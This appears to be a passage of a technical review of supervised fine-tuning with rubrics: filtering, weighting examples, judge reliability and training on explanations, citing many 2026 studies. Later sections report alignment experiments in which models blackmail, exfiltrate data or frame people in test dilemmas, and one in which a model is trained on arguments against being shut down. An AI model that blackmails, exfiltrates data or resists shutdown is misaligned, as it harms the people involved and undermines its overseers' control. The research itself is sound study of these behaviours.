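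A judge can also agree fairly well with people overall but still choose poorly among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole set, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by the judge's scores achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

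Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. The scores were also so coarse that 67% of pairs tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

A rubric with many weighted criteria should produce fewer ties than a single coarse grade. But a kappa calculated on verdicts from many different prompts can still be misleading, for the same reason as Landesberg's overall correlation. Developers should test the judge on groups of answers to the same prompt, with each group as large as the ones it will choose from. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking out one sound run from among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it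 with a single flawed run.

### A comparison on the same tasks

3DCodeFactory, published in November 2026, includes the control that RubricHub's main experiment lacks. Wang and colleagues wanted to train agents that write programs for three-dimensional scenes. An agent is a model that works in steps, for instance by writing code, checking the rendered scene and correcting the code. A DeepSeek model, the teacher, made up to six attempts at each task. GPT-5.6-Terra judged each attempt on stability, appearance, and how well it matched a reference picture and written specifications. For interactive scenes, it also judged whether the controls worked.

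To pass their filter, a run had to score at least 0.5 on every applicable measure and at least 0.6 on average. Once a task had two passing runs, the better one went into the training set.

| Stage | Runs left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All completed runs | 13,312 | 0.670 |
| At least 0.5 on every measure | 10,923 | 0.733 |
| Average of at least 0.6, two runs per task | 10,090 | 0.747 |
| Better run of each pair | 5,045 | 0.791 |

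Requiring a minimum on each measure accounted for about half of the total rise in score, and choosing the better of two runs accounted for just over a third. But the runs that failed a minimum averaged 0.384 overall, so the later threshold of 0.6 would probably have removed most of them anyway. Bad runs in this pool tended to be bad in several ways at once. Required minimums matter more when an answer is excellent except for one broken rule, as answer A is.

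The filter also needed a correction for the judge's bias against complex shapes. Without this correction, its precision was 74.1% instead of the 87.2% reported earlier, so about a quarter of the rejected runs were good.

For the control, Wang and colleagues drew the same number of runs at random from the unfiltered pool, for the same tasks. They then fine-tuned Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on each set, with identical settings. BlenderWorld tests the construction of complex scenes, and the average covers BlenderWorld and two other tests of 3D programming:

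| Training data | BlenderWorld, 27B | Average, 27B | BlenderWorld, 9B | Average, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.02 | 58.66 | 7.16 | 28.50 |
| Random runs | 63.86 | 63.66 | 47.84 | 49.20 |
| Selected runs | 70.13 | 66.78 | 57.91 | 56.31 |

Selection helped both models on both measures. The selected and random training sets had the same tasks and the same number of runs, so neither easier tasks nor a larger dataset can explain the difference. The two sets even overlapped, and should have shared roughly two fifths of their runs, because each task had about two and a half runs on average.

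Nevertheless, training on randomly chosen runs from the teacher produced between 62% and 80% of the improvement, depending on the model and measure, which is similar to the estimate for RubricHub. Including the intermediate steps also mattered more than selecting the runs. When Wang and colleagues kept only the final code from the selected runs, the larger model scored 58.38 on BlenderWorld instead of 70.13.

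Training on selected runs improved the visual quality of the BlenderWorld scenes more than their compliance with requirements. Half of the BlenderWorld score is the weighted share of task-specific yes-or-no criteria that a scene meets, which is close to instruction following in the narrow sense. On this half, the larger model scored 74.27 after training on random runs and 78.43 after training on selected ones. The other half rates qualities such as proportion and materials, and there the scores were 53.45 and 61.83, a gap twice as large.

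The model trained on random runs also took more steps than the other model, with a median of 178 compared with 160. It repeated edits more often, and 7.8% of its tool calls failed, compared with 4.3%. It had apparently learned the teacher's unproductive habits along with its useful ones.

### Beyond passing the final test

In software and office tasks, a program can often check the final result, so a rubric has to improve on a filter that keeps all successful runs. Such a filter keeps runs that succeeded by luck along with those that used a sound method. An agent may try one wrong approach after another until something passes, and a student model trained on that run will learn the wrong approaches too.

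*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use skills, which are written procedures, sometimes with scripts attached. Each task came with the right skills and five distractors, three of which looked relevant but didn't apply. A rubric scored whether the agent chose the right skills (weight 0.4), followed their key steps (0.3), worked in the right order (0.2) and checked its result (0.1).

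To enter the training set, a run had to pass the final check and score at least 0.95 on the rubric. With so few dimensions, a threshold this high works almost like a required minimum on each. When all four apply, a run that scores below 0.875 on choosing skills can't reach 0.95, even with perfect scores on the other three.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of 50 test tasks that each model solved:

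| Training data | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 |
| Runs that passed the final check | 6 | 18 |
| Also filtered with the initial rubrics | 16 | 28 |
| Also filtered with the revised rubrics | 24 | 32 |
| Revised rubrics without the order of steps | 18 | 26 |
| Revised rubrics without the agent's own checks | 24 | 28 |
| Revised rubrics without the key steps | 10 | 16 |

Training on every successful run barely changed performance, but filtering the runs with rubrics improved it considerably. Most of that improvement disappeared when the rubrics no longer covered the key steps.

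To revise the rubrics, a model read real runs and proposed corrections, and the system adopted a correction only if it improved results on runs the model hadn't seen. In a comparison with human judgments, the share of correct decisions to keep or reject a run rose from 82% to 96%. This is part of the limited direct evidence that a better rubric produces a better student model in SFT.

These results come from few tasks, though, each worth 2 percentage points. The smaller model solved 12 tasks with the revised rubrics and 3 with outcome filtering, and the larger model solved 16 and 9, respectively. Zhu and colleagues also don't give the sizes of the training sets they compared, so the sets may have differed in size as well as quality.

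In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on its own attempts to fix bugs in real software, which removed the influence of a stronger teacher. At each step, the model proposed several actions, and a judge chose one using four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. An attempt entered the training set only if the repaired program passed its tests. The training set contained 500 attempts in every condition.

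Before this training, the model solved 28.0% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36.6% after training on runs selected by their tests alone, 39.3% when the judge also chose among three actions per step, and 42.6% when the judge chose among five. The improvement over tests alone was only 13 or 14 problems with three actions, which could be chance, but a more convincing 30 problems with five.

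Chen and colleagues' survey cites this study as evidence that rubrics capture behaviour that test results miss. The behaviour improved only modestly. With five actions per step, the share of test runs containing an avoidable error fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and the average run shortened from 35.2 to 32.0 steps.

Huang and colleagues also tried a stronger starting model, which solved 48.0% of the problems compared with the judge's 43%. Selection by tests alone lowered the model's score to 46.8%, while adding the rubric with three actions per step gave 50.6%. A judge may therefore be able to improve a model that is better than it at the task.

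However, the judge could see the correct repair whenever it chose an action. Some of the gain may come from steering the agent towards the right files, and the study did not test a judge that saw the repair but not the criteria. Most developers won't have a correct solution to show the judge.

### Trying again with one criterion revealed

Choosing the best answer can't help if all of them are wrong. If the teacher attributes the colour of the sky to the sea in every answer, asking again may produce the same mistake. Showing the teacher the rubric would correct the mistake, but the teacher might then write reasoning that justifies the expected answer without deriving it.

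*Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that require a model to learn something new from a long document and apply it. The teacher first sees only the document and the question. A judge checks its reasoning and answer against a rubric of about seven criteria per question and a reference answer that the teacher never sees. If the attempt fails, the teacher sees one of the criteria it missed and tries again. It sees one more after each further failure.

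For the blue-sky prompt, a teacher that wrote answer A would learn only that the word "scatter" must not appear, while one that wrote B would learn that air sends blue light in all directions more than red light. For B, a single criterion reveals the main fact, because a criterion specific enough for the judge to check is often specific enough to supply the answer.

Jin and colleagues collected 25,060 attempts, about six per question. Of these, 24,163 had a normal length and 21,297 also passed the rubric. Because so many passed, they could not use the rubric to pick the best attempt for each question, so they chose the one that best suited the student model. They preferred reasoning that increased the student's confidence in the reference answer and had steps that were about equally hard for the student to predict. This left 4,179 examples, one per question.

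They tested Qwen3.5-4B on CL-Bench, which has 1,899 tasks and counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion:

| Training data | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.06 |
| Reference answers without reasoning | 9.32 |
| Reasoning by a teacher that saw the reference answer | 8.59 |
| Full method | 12.85 |
| Full method without the rubric filtering and retries | 11.07 |
| Full method without choosing by fit to the student | 11.38 |

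Reasoning written with the answer in view did poorly, which supports their concern that such reasoning justifies the answer after the fact. The comparison isn't clean, though, because that condition used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, while the full method used several strong models.

Removing rubric filtering and retries lowers the score from 12.85 to 11.07, a difference of about 34 tasks. Together, the two steps account for almost half of the gain over the untrained model, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rejecting bad attempts from that of revealing criteria.

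The improvement over the base model is statistically clear, but it may be slightly smaller than the 3.8-percentage-point difference between the scores in the table. Jin and colleagues report 143 tasks that only the trained model solved and 83 that only the base model solved, which is a net gain of 60 tasks, or 3.2 points.

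## Weighting examples instead of discarding them

A filter with a threshold of 0.8 discards an answer with a rubric score of 0.79 as well as one with a score of 0.1. Weighting keeps both and makes the better one count for more. Filtering is the case in which every weight *a* is 0 or 1, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls it a hard version of weighting. Because the weighted loss divides by the sum of the weights, only their ratios matter. Some methods omit this division, so low weights also make the training updates smaller, much like a lower learning rate.

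The simplest choice is to use the rubric score itself as the weight. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical basis for this. They show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning, and they extend the method to data with quality scores. For rubric scores, the argument runs as follows. Suppose the training answers come from a source that writes answer *y* with probability *q*(*y*|*x*), and *S* is the answer's score. Because *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* for every positive number *u*,

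$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[S] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,S\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[S\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The left side is the average rubric score of the student's own answers. The expectation on the right is the weighted SFT objective, so training on it raises a lower bound on that average. The bound loosens as the student moves away from the source, and it applies to the judge's scores, including the judge's errors.

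Good and bad answers may get similar weights under this scheme. Of the three answers about the sky, C, which lacks only the comparison, scored 0.93; A, which uses the banned word, scored 0.79; and B, which gives the wrong cause, scored 0.64. Weighted by score, B still gets 27% of the total weight, compared with 33% if all three were weighted equally.

### Three quality levels in the Bielik models

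Bielik is a family of Polish language models. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2024), in *Bielik 7B v0.1*, fine-tuned the first one on more than 2.3 million instructions with answers, and gave each example one of three weights:

| Weight | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Written by annotators, or taken from two public English collections, OpenHermes-2.5 and orca-math-word-problems-200k |
| 0.7 | Generated from articles in the pretraining data, then checked and corrected by people |
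| 0.5 | Generated in the same way, but not checked |

The weight depends on where an example came from and whether a person checked it, not on a rubric score, so a wrong answer in OpenHermes counts twice as much as an excellent answer that nobody checked. The English collections supplied half the instructions, so at least half the examples had full weight.

The model's headline results don't show whether the weights helped. It scored 9 percentage points higher on the RAG Reader task than Mistral-7B-v0.1, the model it was built from. But Ociepa and colleagues had also continued pretraining on 36 billion tokens, mostly Polish, added their instruction data and changed how the learning rate was set. To isolate the effect of the weights, they would have had to train a second model on the same examples with every weight equal to 1. The larger model in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis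 and colleagues, 2025) also uses a weighted loss, and its comparisons with other organizations' models don't isolate the effect of the weights either.

### Length can outweigh quality

In Bielik 11B v2, the loss for an answer is a weighted sum over its tokens, without division by the answer's length. Suppose a batch contains a short answer of high quality and two longer ones of medium and low quality:

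| Quality | Weight | Tokens | Share with summed tokens | Share with an average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 100 | 17% | 45% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 400 | 48% | 32% |
| Low | 0.5 | 400 | 34% | 23% |

Multiplying each answer's token count by its weight gives 100, 280 and 200. The worst answer therefore has twice as many weighted tokens as the best one, despite having half its weight. An answer's effect on the model also depends on how well the model already predicts each token. Dividing each answer's loss by its length before applying the weight restores the intended order.

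*TailSFT* (2026) likewise counts every answer token in a batch equally, following the convention of the open OLMo 3 models. For the 7-billion-parameter Bielik model, Ociepa and colleagues adjusted for length by multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of a batch's token count to a baseline. This changes the weight of whole batches but not the relative weights of examples within a batch.

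Averaging the loss within each answer gives each token of a long answer less influence than each token of a short one with the same weight. This is usually acceptable for instruction following, because a rubric score describes the whole answer. Summing the loss over tokens is riskier with rubrics that only award points. Long answers tend to score higher on these rubrics and so get larger weights, and summing increases their influence again because they have more tokens.

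### Turning a score into a weight

With continuous scores, a developer can choose how sharply the weights rise with quality. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, use a bounded power mapping. For a score *s* between 0 and 1,

$$a = a_{\min} + s^{\gamma}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

The limits are the weights for scores of 0 and 1, and their ratio caps how much more the best example can count than the worst. The exponent γ determines what happens in between. With γ = 1 the weight rises in a straight line. A larger exponent pulls middling scores down towards the lower limit, and an exponent below 1 pushes them up. With limits of 0.2 and 1, the answers about the sky would get these weights:

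| Exponent | C (score 0.93) | A (score 0.79) | B (score 0.64) | B's weight relative to C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 42% |

Even with an exponent of 4, the false explanation gets 42% of the best answer's weight. A minimum weight above zero keeps every example in training, so a developer who wants to exclude false answers still needs a required criterion that sets their weight to 0.

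Liang and colleagues used the mapping for multimodal sentiment analysis, in which a model judges a speaker's mood from words, voice and video. They made one altered copy of each training clip, with a different visual style and voice. A small network, not a written rubric, scored how well each copy preserved the emotion. The original clips kept a weight of 1. The table gives the accuracy on CH-SIMS, a Chinese dataset:

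| Weights for the altered copies | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 61.05 | 89.28 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 62.58 | 89.06 |
| Exponent 1 | 61.49 | 90.15 |
| Exponent 2 | 59.08 | 88.62 |
| Exponent 4 | 51.86 | 84.25 |

The default exponent of 1 beat uniform weights by less than a point on both measures. Elsewhere in the paper, an unweighted run on the same clips scored 62.58 and 89.06. The two unweighted results differ by 1.5 points on the five-class measure, which is more than the apparent gain from weighting. The published weights also may not follow the formula exactly, because their correlation with the scores is 0.91, and an exponent of 1 should give a correlation of 1.

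The harm from a large exponent is much clearer. Overly sharp weights can discard useful data almost as thoroughly as a strict threshold. The copies had an average score of 0.66, which becomes 0.19 when raised to the fourth power, so most copies counted for little. The results fell to about the level of training on the original clips alone (52.08 and 85.10).

Other mappings depend on the rest of the batch. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, give the lowest-scoring example in each batch a weight of 0, the highest a weight of 1, and the rest a proportionate weight in between. In a batch of the three sky answers, C would get 1, A 0.5 and B 0. This spreads out scores that lie close together, but the lowest-scoring example gets a weight of 0 even if every example in the batch is excellent.

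A developer can also make the weight proportional to e<sup>*S*/β</sup>. With β = 1, C counts 1.3 times as much as B, and with β = 0.1, 17 times as much. The exponential form comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, where β is the strength of the penalty. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives its weights this way.

### Weights from the model being trained

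Several recent methods derive the weights from the student model instead of from written criteria. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the student attempt each problem, usually twice, and sets the weight to 1 minus its success rate. The student still trains on the expert solution, but a problem it solves on every attempt gets a weight of 0.

*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weights examples partly by their loss. Early in training, it favours examples that the original model predicts well, to protect the model's existing abilities. Later, it favours examples that the current model predicts badly. A further term favours examples unlike the others. *TailSFT* compares an example's current loss with its loss before training and temporarily drops some of the examples that the model has already learned.

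Zhang and colleagues estimate an example's influence on a small set of curated examples. They measure how much the loss on an answer falls when the student sees the three most similar curated examples first:

$$s = \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{curated examples})$$

A large fall means the answer has something in common with the curated ones. When the curated set came from the sports section of Yahoo Answers, sports questions scored highest on average.

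These signals can help us find problems that don't affect a rubric score. A simple, flawless answer scores 14/14 on the blue-sky rubric even if the student could already have written it, and ten near-copies would each score 14/14 as well. We can detect the first problem using the student's success rate and the second using the diversity term in DRIVE.

However, a student's probabilities don't reliably show whether an answer breaks a requirement. If an answer has 130 words and the limit is 120, every word in it may be as predictable as in a correct answer. The claim that the sky reflects the sea may also have a low loss, since it is a common misconception in plain language. A high loss may mean that the answer is wrong or only that it is new to the student. The success rate is even less reliable when the reference answer is wrong, because a student that solves the problem correctly fails every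 comparison with the reference, and the faulty example gets full weight. Wen and colleagues therefore assume expert solutions and a reliable program to check the answers, and they have not validated the method on open-ended writing.

Weighting by estimated influence can favour answers that resemble a curated set of good ones, but the scores depend on that set. If the curated answers ignore word limits, other answers won't score lower for ignoring them too. A rubric can include the word limit as an explicit criterion, but where code can't check a criterion, the judge's verdicts can be noisy.

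The two kinds of signal can be combined. DRIVE's weights include an optional factor for each example's quality, which is the same for all examples by default. Liu and colleagues tested a version that bases this factor on the text's entropy, a statistical measure of its unpredictability. A rubric score could be used instead of entropy.

### Weighting, filtering and uniform training compared

Zhang and colleagues compare weighting and filtering most directly, because they used the same scores for both. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Yahoo Answers, and GPT-4o judged which of two models' answers was closer in meaning to the reference answer. The weighted model won 78.9% of comparisons with a uniformly trained model. Models trained on only the top-scoring half, quarter and tenth of the examples won 40.8%, 48.7% and 40.1% of comparisons with the weighted model. The best filter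 almost matched weighting, so most of the gain over uniform training came from having useful scores rather than from using them as weights. Weighting did, however, remove the need to search for a good threshold. Each result comes from a single training run.

Wen and colleagues compared continuous weights with 0-or-1 weights, which dropped a problem only if the student solved it in all four attempts. They also tested random weights with the same average as the continuous ones, to check whether smaller updates alone explained the result. On GPQA-Diamond, their 600-million-parameter model scored 20.7% with continuous weights, 15.2% with either 0-or-1 or random weights, and 15.7% with uniform training. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so the gain may come from giving more answers in the expected format. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model scored 24.0% with continuous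 weights and 24.2% with uniform training.

OpenChat comes closest to the subject of instruction following. Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, some 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with GPT-3.5. They gave the GPT-4 conversations a weight of 1 and the others 0.1. If the conversations are equally long, this raises the GPT-4 share of the total weight from 9% to 48%. They also tested a label in each prompt that named the source, and always used the GPT-4 label when running the finished model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and against GPT-3.5 on the other two tests:

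| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 |
| Weights | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 |
| Source labels | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| Weights and source labels | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 |

Weights alone raised the average from 52.7 to 60.5, but discarding the GPT-3.5 conversations raised it further. (The paper gives an average of 64.5 for that filter, but the three scores in the table average 67.9, so at least one figure is wrong.) Source labels helped much more than weighting or discarding because, unlike weights, they let the student learn from the weaker answers without imitating them when it is used. Adding weights to the labels gained another 3.3 points.

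Wang and colleagues describe these as tests of instruction-following ability, but all three rely on a model judge's overall preference. Each conversation's weight depends on its source, so a GPT-4 answer that exceeds a word limit has ten times the weight of a GPT-3.5 answer that stays within it.

None of these three comparisons used scores from written criteria or measured compliance with explicit requirements, as IFEval does. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics has headings for selection and distillation in SFT, but none for weighting. The case for weighting by rubric score to improve instruction following therefore rests mainly on theory and on experiments with other scores and tasks.

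## Training on explanations drawn from the criteria

Besides filtering and weighting answers, developers can use the criteria to explain them. There are four main procedures, which would treat the blue-sky prompt as follows:

| Procedure | What the student learns to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the answer | An answer that includes its own justification | "You asked for at most 120 words, so I'll keep this short. Sunlight is…" |
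| Reasoning from written rules | Reasoning that applies the rules, then an answer | A passage that works through the word limit and the banned word, then the explanation of the sky |
| Rubric first | A list of criteria, then an answer | The five criteria, then the explanation of the sky |
| Rubric for the teacher only | An answer | The explanation of the sky alone |

When an answer explains how it meets a requirement, the explanation can break that requirement. For example, "I avoided the word 'scatter'" contains the banned word, so a program checking for it would fail the answer. The sentence also uses up five of the 120 words. For explicit requirements, it is safer to put the explanation in a separate part that a program removes before anyone reads or scores the answer.

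### A stated reason and an irrelevant sentence

Adding a reason also adds text, which may have an effect of its own. To separate the two effects, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used a simple behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. In another version of the data, every solution began with the model stating that it always boxes its final answer. They then counted how often the model boxed its answers to other kinds of prompt, such as requests for gift ideas or technical help. Boxing stands in for habits that developers want everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company.

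| Opening sentence in the training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5 |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4 |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5 |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5 |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7 |

The model learned to box answers to mathematics problems and little else when trained on examples alone, but it boxed nearly everything when the examples included the stated reason. This seems to be partly because the model tends to box its answers once it has written that it does so. Six other open models, without any training, also boxed more answers when their replies began with an instruction to do so. This explains why the model did just as well with the boxed answer masked out of the loss, since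 it could already box its answers and only had to learn to write the sentence saying that it does.

The most effective irrelevant sentence never mentions boxes, yet it produced 62% of the increase that the real reason did. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. They note that the word "problems" may encourage a formatted answer, but the sentence about effort also had a large effect. Researchers who compared only training with and without reasons would have credited the reasons with the entire increase. Studies of rationales therefore need a control with irrelevant text of similar length, much as studies of filtering need a random control.

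The "reason" in this experiment is also a general rule rather than a justification, which is risky for instruction following because most requirements apply to a single prompt. Training on "I always write fewer than 120 words" might make the student brief everywhere, while "you asked for at most 120 words" ties the limit to the request. The experiment didn't test training on such conditional reasons. When the researchers put conditional instructions at the start of the six open models' replies, the models were better at using boxes where they should than at omitting them where they should not appear.

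The same study also tested a richer behaviour, concern for animal welfare. GPT-4.1 answered 500 everyday questions, such as whether to kill or move a harmless spider, five times each. It then rewrote each answer to make the moral reasons more explicit, and rewrote that version to give the same advice for only practical reasons, such as avoiding mess. On 200 new prompts, a small Qwen model showed more concern for animals after training on the moral reasons than on the practical ones. It still gave normal answers to coding questions.

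However, the score measured how much concern an answer expressed, and the practical version no longer expressed any. The student clearly learned to give moral reasons in new situations, but the score doesn't show whether its advice changed. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

### Reasoning from a written policy

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the first method, to its authors' knowledge, to align reasoning models with curated examples of reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the SFT stage in three steps:

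1. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A reward model scores the results and removes the poor ones.
3. The student trains on the prompt, reasoning and answer, without the policy.

In OpenAI's version, the reward model sees the policy too, so the same text guides both the writing and the filtering. If π is the policy, the student minimises

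$$-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x), \qquad (r,y) \sim p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, \pi)$$

The student doesn't see π, so it has to learn which rules apply and recall them from its parameters. This training suits rules that hold across many prompts, such as "check every stated limit before answering." It is less useful for the 120-word limit, which the student can read in the prompt.

The method combines a strong teacher, a policy and a filter, so an improvement in the student doesn't show which of them caused it. The survey also cites a later comparison in which simple reasoning led to comparable safety, so elaborate reasoning may not be necessary.

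Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared filtering and reasoning more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They turned off the model's hidden reasoning, so any explanation in the training data was part of the visible answer.

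| Training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, filtered to remove harmful choices (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, filtered, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

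A judge had checked that every example in the filtered dataset showed the right choice, yet training on about 10,000 of them removed less than a third of the harmful actions. Filtering by the score of a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer, worked even worse. To get answers with ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the teacher's prompt and deleted those instructions before training. They also applied the same filter for harmful choices. Both datasets therefore showed correct behaviour, but training on the one with explicit reasoning worked far better. The results were similar when they cut all the datasets to 8,000 examples.

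The advice dataset was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Claude drafted each answer, reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), and rewrote the answer to match that section. Without the rewriting, the dataset barely helped. Skipping an earlier step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%.

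Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results suggest this, but rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can improve both the advice and the reasons for it. The added instructions could also have led to better choices in ways the filter didn't check. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and change only the reasons, as the animal-welfare experiment did. The tests also measured harmful actions, not compliance with a prompt's explicit requirements.

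Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In May 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues published a related method, Model-Spec Midtraining, which adds a training stage before SFT. In this stage, the student trains on synthetic documents about a specification, a written description of the values the student should have. In the version that de la Fuente and Conmy examined, the specification was a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the student, Qwen3-32B, less self-interested. Qwen3-32B then trained on reasoning and answers by Claude Opus that applied this philosophy.

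De la Fuente and Conmy tested two of the released models in scenarios that tempted them to commit murder or exfiltrate data. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over the two kinds of scenario, was 12.3% after SFT alone and 4.3% with the documents added, compared with 40–46% for the untrained model. The documents lowered the exfiltration rate from 20.0% to zero, but the murder rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. After further training on ordinary answers, the model trained without the documents lost up to 88% of its improvement, and the model trained with them lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

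### The cost of a teacher's explanations

Training on explanations written by a strong teacher model can damage abilities unrelated to the behaviour they teach. To measure this, de la Fuente and Conmy had different models rewrite the same GPT-4.1 answers about animal welfare with more explicit reasons. They did the same with answers in which an AI system argues against being shut down. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

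The student model scored 73–74% before training. After training on rewrites in its own words, it scored 67% on the welfare data and 69% on the shutdown data. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 57–60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered scores no more than the student's own did, so the teacher's strength wasn't the problem. Scores fell more when the student found the text less predictable. The effect also varied by test. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, there was no clear difference between training on GPT-4.1's rewrites and training on the student's own.

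The explanations that did the most damage also tended to teach the behaviour best. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced stronger concern for animals and stronger resistance to shutdown than the student's own. The same trade-off appeared in the Model-Spec setting, where the researchers retrained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 of the Claude-written examples and compared several remedies:

| Training data | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Misaligned actions (%) |
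|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's explanations and answers | 48.0 | about 2 |
| The student's own explanations and answers | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude's examples, then the student's ordinary answers | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Claude's examples mixed with the student's ordinary answers | 68.7 | 4.0 |

The ordinary answers were the student's own replies to 2,956 generic prompts unrelated to the philosophy. They made up 23% of the mixed dataset and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Training on them only after the other training also recovered the accuracy, but erased the behaviour. When Claude Sonnet wrote the replies to the same prompts, accuracy stayed low, at 38.9%, which suggests that the student needed practice in its own style, not just more varied data. Some of these results come from separate sessions, so small differences between them mean little.

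Much of the drop in the student's GPQA score came from questions it never finished. In one run, it gave a final answer to only about 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with 98% before training. It was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

A developer who wants to train on explanations of rubric criteria therefore has two reasonable options. One is to have the student write the explanations, keep those that pass the rubric and accept a weaker effect. The other is to use a stronger teacher's explanations and mix in the student's own answers from the start. The experiments tested the second option more thoroughly, but not on instruction following.

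### Writing the rubric before the answer

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its own criteria before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied for 5,000 prompts. The SFT loss covers both the rubric and the answer, as with any rationale that comes before the answer. Markers separate the two, so a program can remove the rubric afterwards.

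The comparison models learned either to answer directly or to reason freely before answering. All three then had further training by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model met every requirement in IFEval and IFBench, and the score on InfoBench, which has more open-ended instructions:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
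| None beyond pretraining | 50.3 | 16.3 | 72.1 | 46.2 |
| SFT on answers | 57.3 | 18.0 | 78.3 | 51.2 |
| SFT on free reasoning and answers | 52.7 | 24.8 | 78.4 | 52.0 |
| SFT on rubrics and answers | 61.0 | 19.1 | 79.6 | 53.2 |
| Free reasoning, SFT and reinforcement learning | 59.7 | 22.1 | 80.2 | 54.0 |
| Rubrics, SFT and reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 57.9 |

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 3.87 points over free reasoning after reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, the gain was 1.25 points. On IFEval, the rubrics beat direct answers by 3.7 points and free reasoning by 8.3. But on IFBench, which has unfamiliar kinds of requirement, free reasoning beat the rubrics by nearly 6 points, or about 17 prompts. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, although its difference on IFBench was only about a point.

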